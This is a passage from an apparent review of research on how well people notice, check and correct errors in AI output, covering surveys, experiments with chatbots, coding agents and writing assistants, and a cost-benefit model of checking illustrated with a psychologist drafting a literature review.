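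Surveys of users fit this account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 58% of the people who had experienced hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by their poor quality, and another 5% relied on intuition or common sense. These answers describe errors that people caught, so they would include a well-written hallucination only if someone had found it by other means. The survey also showed respondents an example of a hallucination, which unsettled a few of them. One, who had used the tool to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." This respondent had only now begun to wonder what was wrong with those summaries.

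Some users check for errors that aren't apparent to them. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 46% of the students' comments on how they identify hallucinations mentioned verification. Of these, 70% involved another source, such as lecture slides or running the code, which can reveal a mistake that looked fine. The other 30% involved going back to the same tool, for example to ask how confident it was. Two students said that they could not identify hallucinations.

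In a YouGov survey of Britons, 17% of those who use AI to find facts said they had never noticed it being wrong or making things up, as did 11% of those who use it for this every day. Someone who asks one question a day of a tool that is wrong 1% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without a wrong answer. Some of the 11% may have received no wrong answers because they started recently or ask only easy questions, but many of the long-term users among them have probably accepted errors without knowing it.

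YouGov also found that people who often encountered hallucinations trusted AI less. Only 21% of them gave chatbots a trust score of 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% of people who encountered hallucinations infrequently or never. Noticing errors may reduce trust, or people who trust the tool may look less closely and so notice fewer errors. A single survey is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

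### Whether people learn from a tool that is always wrong

If people learn from experience when to doubt a tool, they should learn to doubt one that is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a series of experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first two, 251 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, which the student felt unsure about.

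Students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while those in the second did not. The table shows how often students adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students got no feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Even with feedback, most students still followed the previously wrong chatbot on the fifth question.

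The researchers ran these two experiments at different times, so in a third they randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback. They also made persuasion harder by having the chatbot argue against a correct answer that people held with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, the chatbot succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

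People without feedback still noticed some of the chatbot's errors. When it disagreed with them on the first four questions of the second experiment, they accepted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But they never found out that they had been right to reject nearly half of those wrong answers, and they were no warier on the next question. In the exit survey, they rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but no more often than the one that was wrong half the time.

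Real users may learn more than these students did. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, all with high confidence. Students therefore could not judge the chatbot by comparing its answers with their own beliefs. Outside the laboratory, a user whose beliefs are mostly right gets a useful hint each time the tool contradicts one of them. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, with simpler kinds of advice, in which people learned without feedback how good an adviser was. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, whereas ordinary hallucinations involve no such effort.

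For much of her draft, though, the psychologist is in the same position as the students who got no feedback. She has no expectation about how many retirees took part in a trial, so a wrong number doesn't contradict anything she believes.

### How noticed errors change beliefs and skills

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, offers a mathematical model of how checking and learning affect each other. It concerns people who practise judging claims with an AI assistant and receive a correct explanation after each one. They update their belief about the assistant as follows:

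perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + answers seen to be right) / (κ + answers seen)

κ is the weight a user gives to the initial statement about reliability, measured in observed answers. Suppose someone tells the psychologist that her tool is right 90% of the time, and she gives this the weight of 10 answers. She then reads 100 statements, of which 20 are wrong. If she learned whether each one was right, her estimate would be (9 + 80) / 110, or 81%, close to the true 80%. But if she notices only five errors and counts everything else as right, her estimate rises from 90% to (9 + 95) / 110, or 95%, even though she has read 20 errors.

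This second calculation goes beyond Trattner's model, which assumes that the explanations reveal every error. It applies the model's rule for updating beliefs to the information users ordinarily have.

In the model, people check less when they think the assistant is more reliable, and they learn mainly by checking. Each time they make a real attempt to check a claim, they strengthen a rule such as "a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied". Reading the explanation without having checked strengthens the rule only a small fraction as much. This leads to what Trattner calls an "accuracy paradox", in which an assistant that is always right may teach people less about judging claims than one they know to be fallible. The fallible assistant should lose this advantage if the task forces people to check anyway.

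Trattner has simulated this process but not tested it on people. The assumption about explanations is doubtful for beginners, who can learn a good deal from studying worked solutions, as Trattner acknowledges. Everyone in the model also gets correct feedback. Without that feedback, a user who checks badly may be practising a bad method, and one who stops checking is even less likely to find out what she misses.

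Simply using AI tools more is therefore a poor way to learn to catch their errors. Deliberate practice can help. Fan and Chang's students caught more errors after four rounds of evaluating AI drafts.

### Domain expertise

Knowing the subject helps to some extent. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the students were better at telling the chatbot's true claims from its false ones when they felt sure about the question. When they felt unsure, they accepted false claims about as often as true ones. It is easier to resist a wrong answer when you already have your own answer and some reasons for it.

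Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that how much expertise a check requires depends on the task. A student who has forgotten how to integrate a function can still check an AI tool's answer by differentiating it. Other checks take nearly as much competence as doing the work. A psychologist can't judge whether a literature review has left out the most important trials unless she knows the trials, in which case she hardly needs the review. Osano makes this argument for university mathematics, without data, and concludes that students can safely delegate only as much as they can verify.

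Even experts miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. Fan and Chang's students had a higher catch rate (54%), but the errors and working conditions were too different for a fair comparison.

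Part of the reason may be that many errors concern details that experts usually don't memorize, such as the volume number of a 2014 paper. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated AI answers to scholarly questions. Without a list of errors to look for, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. They rarely caught invented citation details, and one expert did so only because the tool had got that expert's own name wrong. When given a list of error types, five of the ten identified false citation details. The experts evidently knew enough to find these errors but had not thought to look for them.

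Feeling knowledgeable protects users even less. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each subject. Those who expected to get more than half right judged GPT-3.5's answers about as poorly as everyone else. Their area under the curve was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and their calibration was nearly the same. Few participants were real experts, so we can't extend the result to specialists. But a user's sense that she knows a subject is weak evidence that she can judge an AI tool's answers about it.

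### When errors become rare

AI tools make fewer mistakes than they used to, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. This could be because people look less closely when errors are rare, and because the errors that remain are subtler.

Experimental evidence suggests that people look less closely when a tool is usually right, though most of it does not involve AI text. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for certain letters with help from a mock system that drew boxes around possible matches. People did better overall when the system was more accurate, but they also accepted a box around the wrong letter more often. They seem to have stopped examining the letters inside the boxes after seeing many correct ones.

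The closest test with a language model is Jones and colleagues' third experiment, although it had a different purpose. People who had learned that the chatbot was right four times out of four accepted its first wrong answer 67% of the time, more than three times as often as people who had learned that it was always wrong. Among people who received no feedback, the chatbot's record made no clear difference. People therefore seem to become less careful because they believe errors are rare, not because errors are actually rare. If so, a tool's good reputation could have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test how well people find errors in a long document, since participants only answered two-choice questions.

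People can also be too suspicious of a good tool. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research showing that people rely more on automated aids that are more reliable, but the increase is smaller than it should be. As a tool improves, users may therefore accept more of its errors and still reject too many of its correct answers.

The claim that the surviving errors are subtler is an inference that none of these studies tests. It is plausible because obvious errors are the easiest for developers to notice and remove, and because software can easily find some of them, such as dead links. Suppose the psychologist's tool improves and a month's reading now contains ten errors instead of 20. The five obvious ones are gone, along with five of the subtle ones. After she checks the text, ten errors remain instead of 15. But her catch rate has fallen from 25% to zero, though her skill and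 effort haven't changed, and it seems to her that the tool has stopped making mistakes.

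## How confidence affects checking and reliance

One sentence in the psychologist's draft says that a trial of 120 retirees found better recall after a half-hour nap. She can leave the sentence alone, or she can spend ten minutes finding the paper and reading its results. The check is worth making if

believed chance of an error × believed chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of checking

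Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the paper does not support the sentence, and an 80% chance that she would notice if it didn't. She expects to spend an hour on corrections and apologies if an error gets through. By her estimates, the check would then save her 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 14.4 minutes on average, assuming she fixes what she catches, and it takes only ten minutes. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

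| | Chance of an error | Chance of catching it | Cost of the error | Value of the check | Worth ten minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 30% | 80% | 60 min | 14.4 min | Yes |
| She trusts the tool more | 10% | 80% | 60 min | 4.8 min | No |
| She trusts her checking less | 30% | 40% | 60 min | 7.2 min | No |
| The sentence matters less | 30% | 80% | 15 min | 3.6 min | No |

Few people do this arithmetic, but some describe a similar comparison. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a quarter of participants said that whether they verify an answer depends on the consequences of a mistake. One participant reported being more likely to verify when a wrong answer would do more harm, when the answer looked more illogical, and when their own knowledge was less useful for judging it.

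The comparison includes only the consequences that affect her or that she cares about. She might be right, for her own purposes, to skip the check even if a false claim in a published review could waste weeks of other people's work.

### Why overrating a check can lead to more checking or less

Suppose she believes she would catch 80% of the errors by reading the results section, but she would catch only 40%. She then spends ten minutes on a check worth 7.2 minutes. The false reassurance matters more than the lost time. Out of 100 sentences like this one, 30 are wrong. She believes that checking them all would catch 24 errors and leave six among the 76 sentences that pass, or 8%. It would actually catch 12 and leave 18 among the 88 that pass, or 20%.

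In this case, overestimating her ability makes the user check more. She checks less if she overrates a quick glance. Suppose she would catch 80% of errors by opening the source, but could also just reread the sentence and ask herself whether it sounds right.

| | Cost | Errors caught | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the source | 10 min | 80% | 14.4 min | 4.4 min |
| A glance, as she imagines it | 1 min | 60% | 10.8 min | 9.8 min |
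| A glance, in reality | 1 min | 10% | 1.8 min | 0.8 min |

She chooses the glance because she thinks it gains her more than twice as much as opening the source. She could still open the source afterwards, but she won't think it worthwhile, because she believes that only 15% of the sentences that still seem right after a glance are wrong. At that rate, opening the source would be worth about seven minutes. In fact 28% of them are wrong, so opening it is worth more than 13 minutes.

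One survey could therefore correctly find that overconfident users check often, and another that they check rarely, depending on which kind of check the users overrate.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of people's problem-solving with AI, reports that participants were much more confident in their ability to verify solutions than their success at identifying wrong ones justified. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which misplaced confidence increases reliance on AI and reduces scrutiny. This loop is plausible for people who overestimate how many errors they can catch at a glance, but a gap between confidence and ability is not enough to establish it, since the same gap could also make people check more.

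### Confidence and critical thinking at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and, for each one, rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They reported thinking critically during 59% of the tasks.

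People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output reported more. The paper gives the change in log odds per point of confidence as −0.69 for the AI, 0.26 for doing the task and 0.31 for evaluating the output. For a task with a 59% chance of critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would go with a chance of about 42%, compared with about 65% for one more point of confidence in doing the task and about 66% for one more in evaluating the output.

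This fits the comparison above. Someone who trusts the AI sees a smaller chance of an error, and someone who trusts her own evaluation sees a larger chance of catching one. The reasons that participants gave for not thinking critically fit it too:

- 83 participants trusted the tool to do the task (a low chance of an error).
- 58 had trouble inspecting the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject (a low chance of catching one).
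- 55 thought the task trivial (a low cost of error).
- 44 lacked time (a high cost of checking). One worked in sales and had to meet a daily quota to keep the job.

Another 11 said it was not part of their job. One of them wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to colleagues, which is sensible if the colleagues do check the work.

Lee and colleagues' question covers much more than looking for errors, however. Participants also counted setting goals, rewording prompts and adjusting the tone of an email as critical thinking. In their written answers, 114 people mentioned comparing the output with outside sources, but only 23 mentioned checking the references that the tool itself had given. (More may have done so without mentioning it.)

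The answers are also self-reports, and people who like to think of themselves as careful may both rate their evaluation skills highly and say they thought critically. Lee and colleagues make no causal claim. They also did not test whether anyone's confidence was justified, so the survey can't show whether people who overrate their ability to evaluate AI output check more or less. It is still useful here because it measured confidence in that ability separately from the other two beliefs.

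### People who overrated their scores and rejected good advice

An earlier experiment, reported in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), appears to show the opposite. In it, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions. For each question, participants chose an answer alone, saw an AI system's advice, and then made a final choice. The researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong on two of the first six questions. Participants then estimated how many of their final answers to those six questions were right, and 101 overestimated.

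| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the advice after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate their performance rely too little on AI. The overestimators did reject a lot of good advice. But they were no better at resisting bad advice, as the last row shows, so they were not simply more independent than everyone else. (That row is rough, because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice.)

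The method itself also produces some of this pattern. For example, two people might give the same first answers, each disagree with correct advice on two questions, and both believe they ended up with four right. One switches to the advice both times and scores four, so her estimate is accurate. The other keeps his answers, which lowers his score to two and makes him count as an overestimator, though he may have had no higher opinion of himself than she did.

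A fairer test would measure overestimation on one set of questions and reliance on another. He and colleagues gave everyone a second set of six questions, but used it to test a short tutorial that some participants took between the sets. Among people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The share of right answers rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their score (which could be due to chance) and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated it. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators think too highly of themselves or made them less willing to rely on the AI, but regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. On the second set, people who had taken the tutorial did not do clearly better or worse than people who hadn't.

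### Whether both findings can hold

Both findings can be true, because the two studies measured different beliefs. Lee et al. asked people how confident they were in their abilities but did not test those abilities. He et al. compared what people believed about their final answers with their scores. Neither study asked people how many of the AI's errors they had caught.

The results are also more consistent than they appear. In both studies, people who thought well of their own work relied less on the AI. Relying less looks beneficial in the survey because the outcome was "critical thinking", but harmful in the experiment because the outcome was a score and the AI's advice was usually right. Participants in the experiment got 57% of their final answers right, while the AI was right 67% of the time, so most of them would have done better by copying it. If the AI had been wrong more often than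 the participants, their reluctance to switch answers would have helped them.

People who rely too much on an AI tool can also overestimate their scores. Most of the people who answered law-school questions with GPT-4o relied heavily on it, and as a group they overestimated their scores, apparently because they had a high opinion of the tool. People will probably reject too much advice if they overrate their own reasoning and accept too much if they overrate the tool. People who make either mistake overestimate their scores, so we cannot tell from the estimate alone which mistake a person is making.

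If so, accurate self-confidence should help people rely on AI at the right times. Koch cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which it did, and in which people and AI together also performed better.

### How visible errors change people's willingness to use a tool

People's estimate of the chance of an error should depend on how often the tool has been wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how strongly people respond to a tool's record. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

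The researchers drew a price at random, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them. If the tool works 90% of the time and success wins 50 cents, using it is worth 45 cents.

| Failures in ten attempts | Value of using the tool at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
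| One | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.25 | $0.21 |

When the tool made more errors, its value fell by 20 cents, but people's bids fell by only six cents. After watching the tool succeed nine times out of ten, people bid as if it would work for them about half the time.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts, which might fail even with a good tool, and ten attempts are not much evidence. Still, the groups treated tools with 10% and 50% error rates as fairly similar. Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are more surprising, but found no clear difference (average bids of $0.23 and $0.25).

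The experiment measured whether people were willing to use a tool, but not whether they would check it. Participants also saw every failure and then a summary of the results. The psychologist, who notices only five of the 20 errors in a month's reading, would have much less reason to change her mind about her tool.

### Misjudging how often AI is used and how much time it saves

People may also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 Americans and 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Asked how they would prefer to do each task, one group chose AI 33% of the time. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot on the page and used it 47% of the time. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%.

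Yu and colleagues interpret this as people underestimating their own use of AI. The evidence is indirect, because the two figures come from different people, and the first group stated a preference rather than a prediction. A person might prefer to add two numbers herself and still use a chatbot placed just below the answer box. The second figure also counts anyone who sent the chatbot a single message, including people who only wanted to double-check their answer.

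The results on time are stronger. The researchers asked some people to predict how long the tasks would take, and timed others doing them.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their speed without AI well, but they expected tasks with AI to take half as long as they did. The actual time saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier tasks AI made people about ten seconds slower. Participants spent 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds reading and using the answer, and they seem to have left much of this time out of their predictions.

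In the third study, experience with AI did not correct the mistake. People who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. These differences may just reflect habit, as the researchers measured them only minutes later.

None of these tasks took more than about five minutes, and AI can save a great deal of time on longer ones. Yu and colleagues did not test whether people caught errors either. But a similar mistake could affect checking. If the psychologist compares the few minutes the tool needed with the week she would have spent on the review, she leaves out the five hours it would take to check thirty references at ten minutes each. She has set aside one afternoon. If she also underestimates how often she uses the tool, she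 underestimates how many of its errors she meets.

### What people say about checking

Surveys of the general public provide little evidence of how well people think they check AI output. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, 11% of chatbot users were extremely confident in their "ability to use" chatbots, 26% were very confident and 46% were somewhat confident. Among all adults, including the 51% who don't use chatbots, 18% were extremely or very confident, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

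A user can be confident in using a chatbot without being confident in catching its errors. For example, someone could be very good at writing prompts but not know whether the answers are true.

In the same survey, 45% of people who do not use chatbots named distrust of the information as a major reason. So some of the most suspicious people never have to decide whether to check a chatbot's answer, and chatbot users are probably more trusting than the average adult. Many of them ask questions where errors matter, since 42% say they get medical advice from chatbots.

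A university survey comes closer to the psychologist's situation. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (Saito, Tajika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed business students at Waseda University in Japan who had just finished a thesis. Of the 79 who had used AI, 89% used it to understand and organise the literature. Three quarters worried about the accuracy of its output, and 38% about how it handled citations. Yet on average they rated the improvement in their work at 6.27 out of 7.

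These students may have worried, checked carefully and ended up with better theses, or they may have worried and done little about it. The survey had no question about what they checked, and only 83 of the 230 students in the year replied. Two of the researchers also developed one of the tools that the students rated. In follow-up interviews with eight students, several described ways of resisting a chatbot's tendency to agree with them, such as asking what was wrong with an argument or getting a second opinion from another model. These methods may expose a weak argument, but they don't replace opening the cited paper.

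In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 11% of participants said that they never verify answers. Others verify only some answers, including one participant who checks only those that "seem wrong or unclear" and so relies on a first impression to decide what needs checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "made sense".

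### What people do

Many experiments record whether users reject an AI tool's answer, but not whether they doubt it or check it. In a review of the evidence, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source, successfully or not) and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). A user can be sceptical and never check, check and miss the error, or reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it. All 18 studies in their summary examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

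Blanchard and colleagues are mainly interested in chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or employees. People may see less need to check an answer on an airline's own website, but the researchers found few studies of such chatbots and no good evidence on whether people check them less than other sources. They describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer and a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its site.

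When researchers record checking, it often has little to do with whether the answer is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with the help of a language model and could follow links or search the web. Without a display of the model's uncertainty, the researchers found no clear difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. With one kind of display, people clicked on links more often for wrong answers than for right ones, but still for only 20% of wrong answers, compared with 12% of right ones. A group with another kind of display reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. The higher rate of reported searches does not show that people exaggerate how much they check, because reported searches and clicks are different measures and came from different groups.

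The effort of checking also seems to matter. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people verify AI answers about documents. People who saw an AI-written explanation accepted more answers, including harder-to-check answers that combined information, and missed more of the tool's errors. The paper suggests they were avoiding effort.

The most detailed record of behaviour comes from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), in which Liu, Zhou and colleagues logged every click, scroll, keypress and paste as 77 participants worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, 11 for the article and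 20 for the trip, and counted how many ended up in participants' work.

Liu and colleagues then used a computer to group similar stretches of activity and looked for groups in which people had kept unusually many or few errors.

| Task | People who kept more errors | People who kept fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text afterwards |
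| Article and trip | No comparable pattern | Read the task carefully before starting |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages at the end | Made small edits in specific places |
| Survival ranking | Returned to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer once, then ranked the items themselves |

(For the survival ranking, "errors" means how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.)

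Some of these signs are nearly the same thing as the result, since a person who pastes whole paragraphs containing errors will have errors in her itinerary unless she removes them later. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before the chatbot has any influence. One participant who did well had already formed an idea of what to say and fitted the chatbot's text to it. Having an idea beforehand gives people something to compare the answer with, though careful people may simply be more likely both to read the task first and to catch errors.

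The logs also show that nine people in the survival task paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then followed the chatbot's wrong ranking. A survey would probably miss this pattern. Liu and colleagues interpret the pause as hesitation. If they are right, these people were sceptical and might truthfully have said afterwards that they had questioned the answer. But the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors with convincing reasons, so asking it for an explanation could only make the wrong ranking look better.

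## From noticing an error to correcting it

A user can suspect an error, check for it and still leave it in the text. Suppose the psychologist's draft says "napping improves memory in older adults" and cites a study in which forty healthy retirees recalled more words on the evening after a nap. To correct the sentence, she has to get through five steps, which together make up control over the tool's output:

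1. Begin a check. She has to decide that this sentence needs one.
2. Produce evidence that could reveal the error. Opening the link shows her that the paper exists and is about naps, but this would be just as true if the sentence were sound. She has to read the methods and results.
3. Recognise what the evidence means. She has to see that one evening's word recall in forty healthy people does not support such a broad claim.
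4. Repair the error. Her new sentence has to match what the study found, without a new mistake.
5. Confirm the repair. She has to compare the new sentence with the paper and look for other places, such as her summary, that repeat the old claim.

Suppose she succeeds 90% of the time at every step she reaches. Out of 100 errors, she begins a check on 90, produces revealing evidence about 81, recognises 73 and repairs 66:

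0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

At the confirmation step, she can return to the seven errors that she recognised but repaired badly. If she notices 90% of the bad repairs and fixes 90% of those, she corrects about six more errors. That leaves 28, including 27 that she never recognised. To repair 90 of the 100 errors at the first attempt, she would need a success rate above 97% at each of the first four steps.

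This arithmetic may explain some of the overestimation. The user can remember how much she checked, and she knows that she fixed nearly all of the errors she recognised. But she doesn't know which of her checks could not have revealed an error, or which evidence she misread.

### Where programmers' checks failed

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, counted the losses at each step. They had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a tool that edits the program directly. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Code with the obvious defect failed automatic tests, but code with the silent defect passed them.

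Participants had to pass these tests before handing in their work, and they knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had performed.

In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not expose this error, and neither might a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

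The table shows how many attempts at the silent-defect tasks reached each stage. The researchers split producing evidence into two stages: aiming at a relevant requirement and getting a result that could reveal the defect.

| | Round one (36 attempts) | Round two (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
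| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| Fixed it | 9 (25%) | 17 (49%) |

In each round, one more participant fixed the defect by another route, which brings the totals to 27.8% and 51.4%.

Participants most often failed by starting a check that did not test anything relevant. This happened in 15 of the 33 first-round attempts that went beyond the compulsory tests, typically when the participant reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code. Failures at later stages were less common. Over both rounds, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not understand it five times, and recognised a defect but did not fix it four times.

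Participants did better in the second round, but they were no more likely to begin a check. The improvement was statistically clear for recognising and fixing defects, but not for the earlier stages. Before the second round, participants had gained practice and learned their first-round results, feedback that users of ordinary AI tools seldom get. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

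An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When the silent defect came directly after a task with an obvious one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

Participants who rated their programming skill as beginner fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate and 57% for advanced. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

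### How the programmers judged their own checking

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had left a silent defect in place. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.2 and 3.9.

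High confidence may have been reasonable on average, since two thirds of the tasks had no defect or one that the tests exposed. But confidence hardly fell on the tasks where a defect remained. On the hardest task, one of 12 participants fixed the defect, and average confidence was still 4.1.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Finding a defect may make people feel thorough, though. People who generally rated themselves highly did not clearly spend more time or run more code than others. The psychologist may therefore learn more from asking herself whether she checked this draft unusually carefully than from asking whether she is a careful person.

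Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the finished program, but not how many defects they thought they had caught. The ratings therefore show misplaced confidence in an answer more directly than they show that participants overestimated their ability to detect errors.

These were short software tasks with planted defects, so applying the results to writing is an inference. Programmers can run a function and compare the output with the expected result, while the psychologist has to find and interpret a paper. But the largest loss probably occurs in writing too. Checking that thirty links work is much like rerunning the example supplied with a task, because neither is likely to reveal the error.

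### Errors left in cover letters

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants use one to write a cover letter in up to 20 minutes. When participants pressed a key, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers deliberately put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

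Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated suggestions. This second group accepted more faulty suggestions per word and handed in letters with more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The researchers had expected this group to exercise better control. Two raters found no clear difference between the groups in the letters' relevance, flow or tone.

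Participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes. In interviews, some said they avoided the faulty suggestions, and others said they accepted them and then removed the mistakes. Nobody described leaving a mistake in, but the researchers' records suggest that some participants did. A user can know that a tool makes mistakes and still miss one in a sentence that otherwise fits.

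Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. Only 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference affected which suggestions people accepted, but it may have affected Grammarly's count, which also includes participants' own mistakes. The study provides some evidence that understanding a tool does not guarantee good checking, but weaker evidence that it makes checking worse.

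Both groups felt strongly in control. They attributed this to options such as asking for suggestions when they wanted and editing or rejecting them. "I could reject all of them or I could choose an option," one participant said. Writers have this freedom even if they reject the wrong suggestions.

### Repairs that introduce new errors

When a user asks an AI tool to fix an error they have noticed, the tool may change something else. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the models changed the essays' meaning significantly. The researchers measured this mainly with a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, which can also change with the wording.

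One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A grammar edit by Claude Haiku changed the quoted clause to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the comparison but left the conclusion unchanged. A reader looking for grammar mistakes would find none in the new clause.

The user therefore needs the old version to confirm a correction. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes the same difficulty with changes to a display, which people can identify only if they remember what was there before. If the psychologist asks for a corrected paragraph and pastes it over the old one, she may see that the paragraph has changed but not know what is different.

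Some users also rely on the tool to confirm their corrections. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), an account of undergraduate mathematics research, describes students who asked an AI tool to flag errors in their papers, made the suggested changes and repeated this until the tool reported no errors. The students started the checks and made the changes, but they relied on the tool both to identify errors and to determine when to stop. Repeating the process would not catch an error that the tool consistently missed.

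### Influence that writers did not notice

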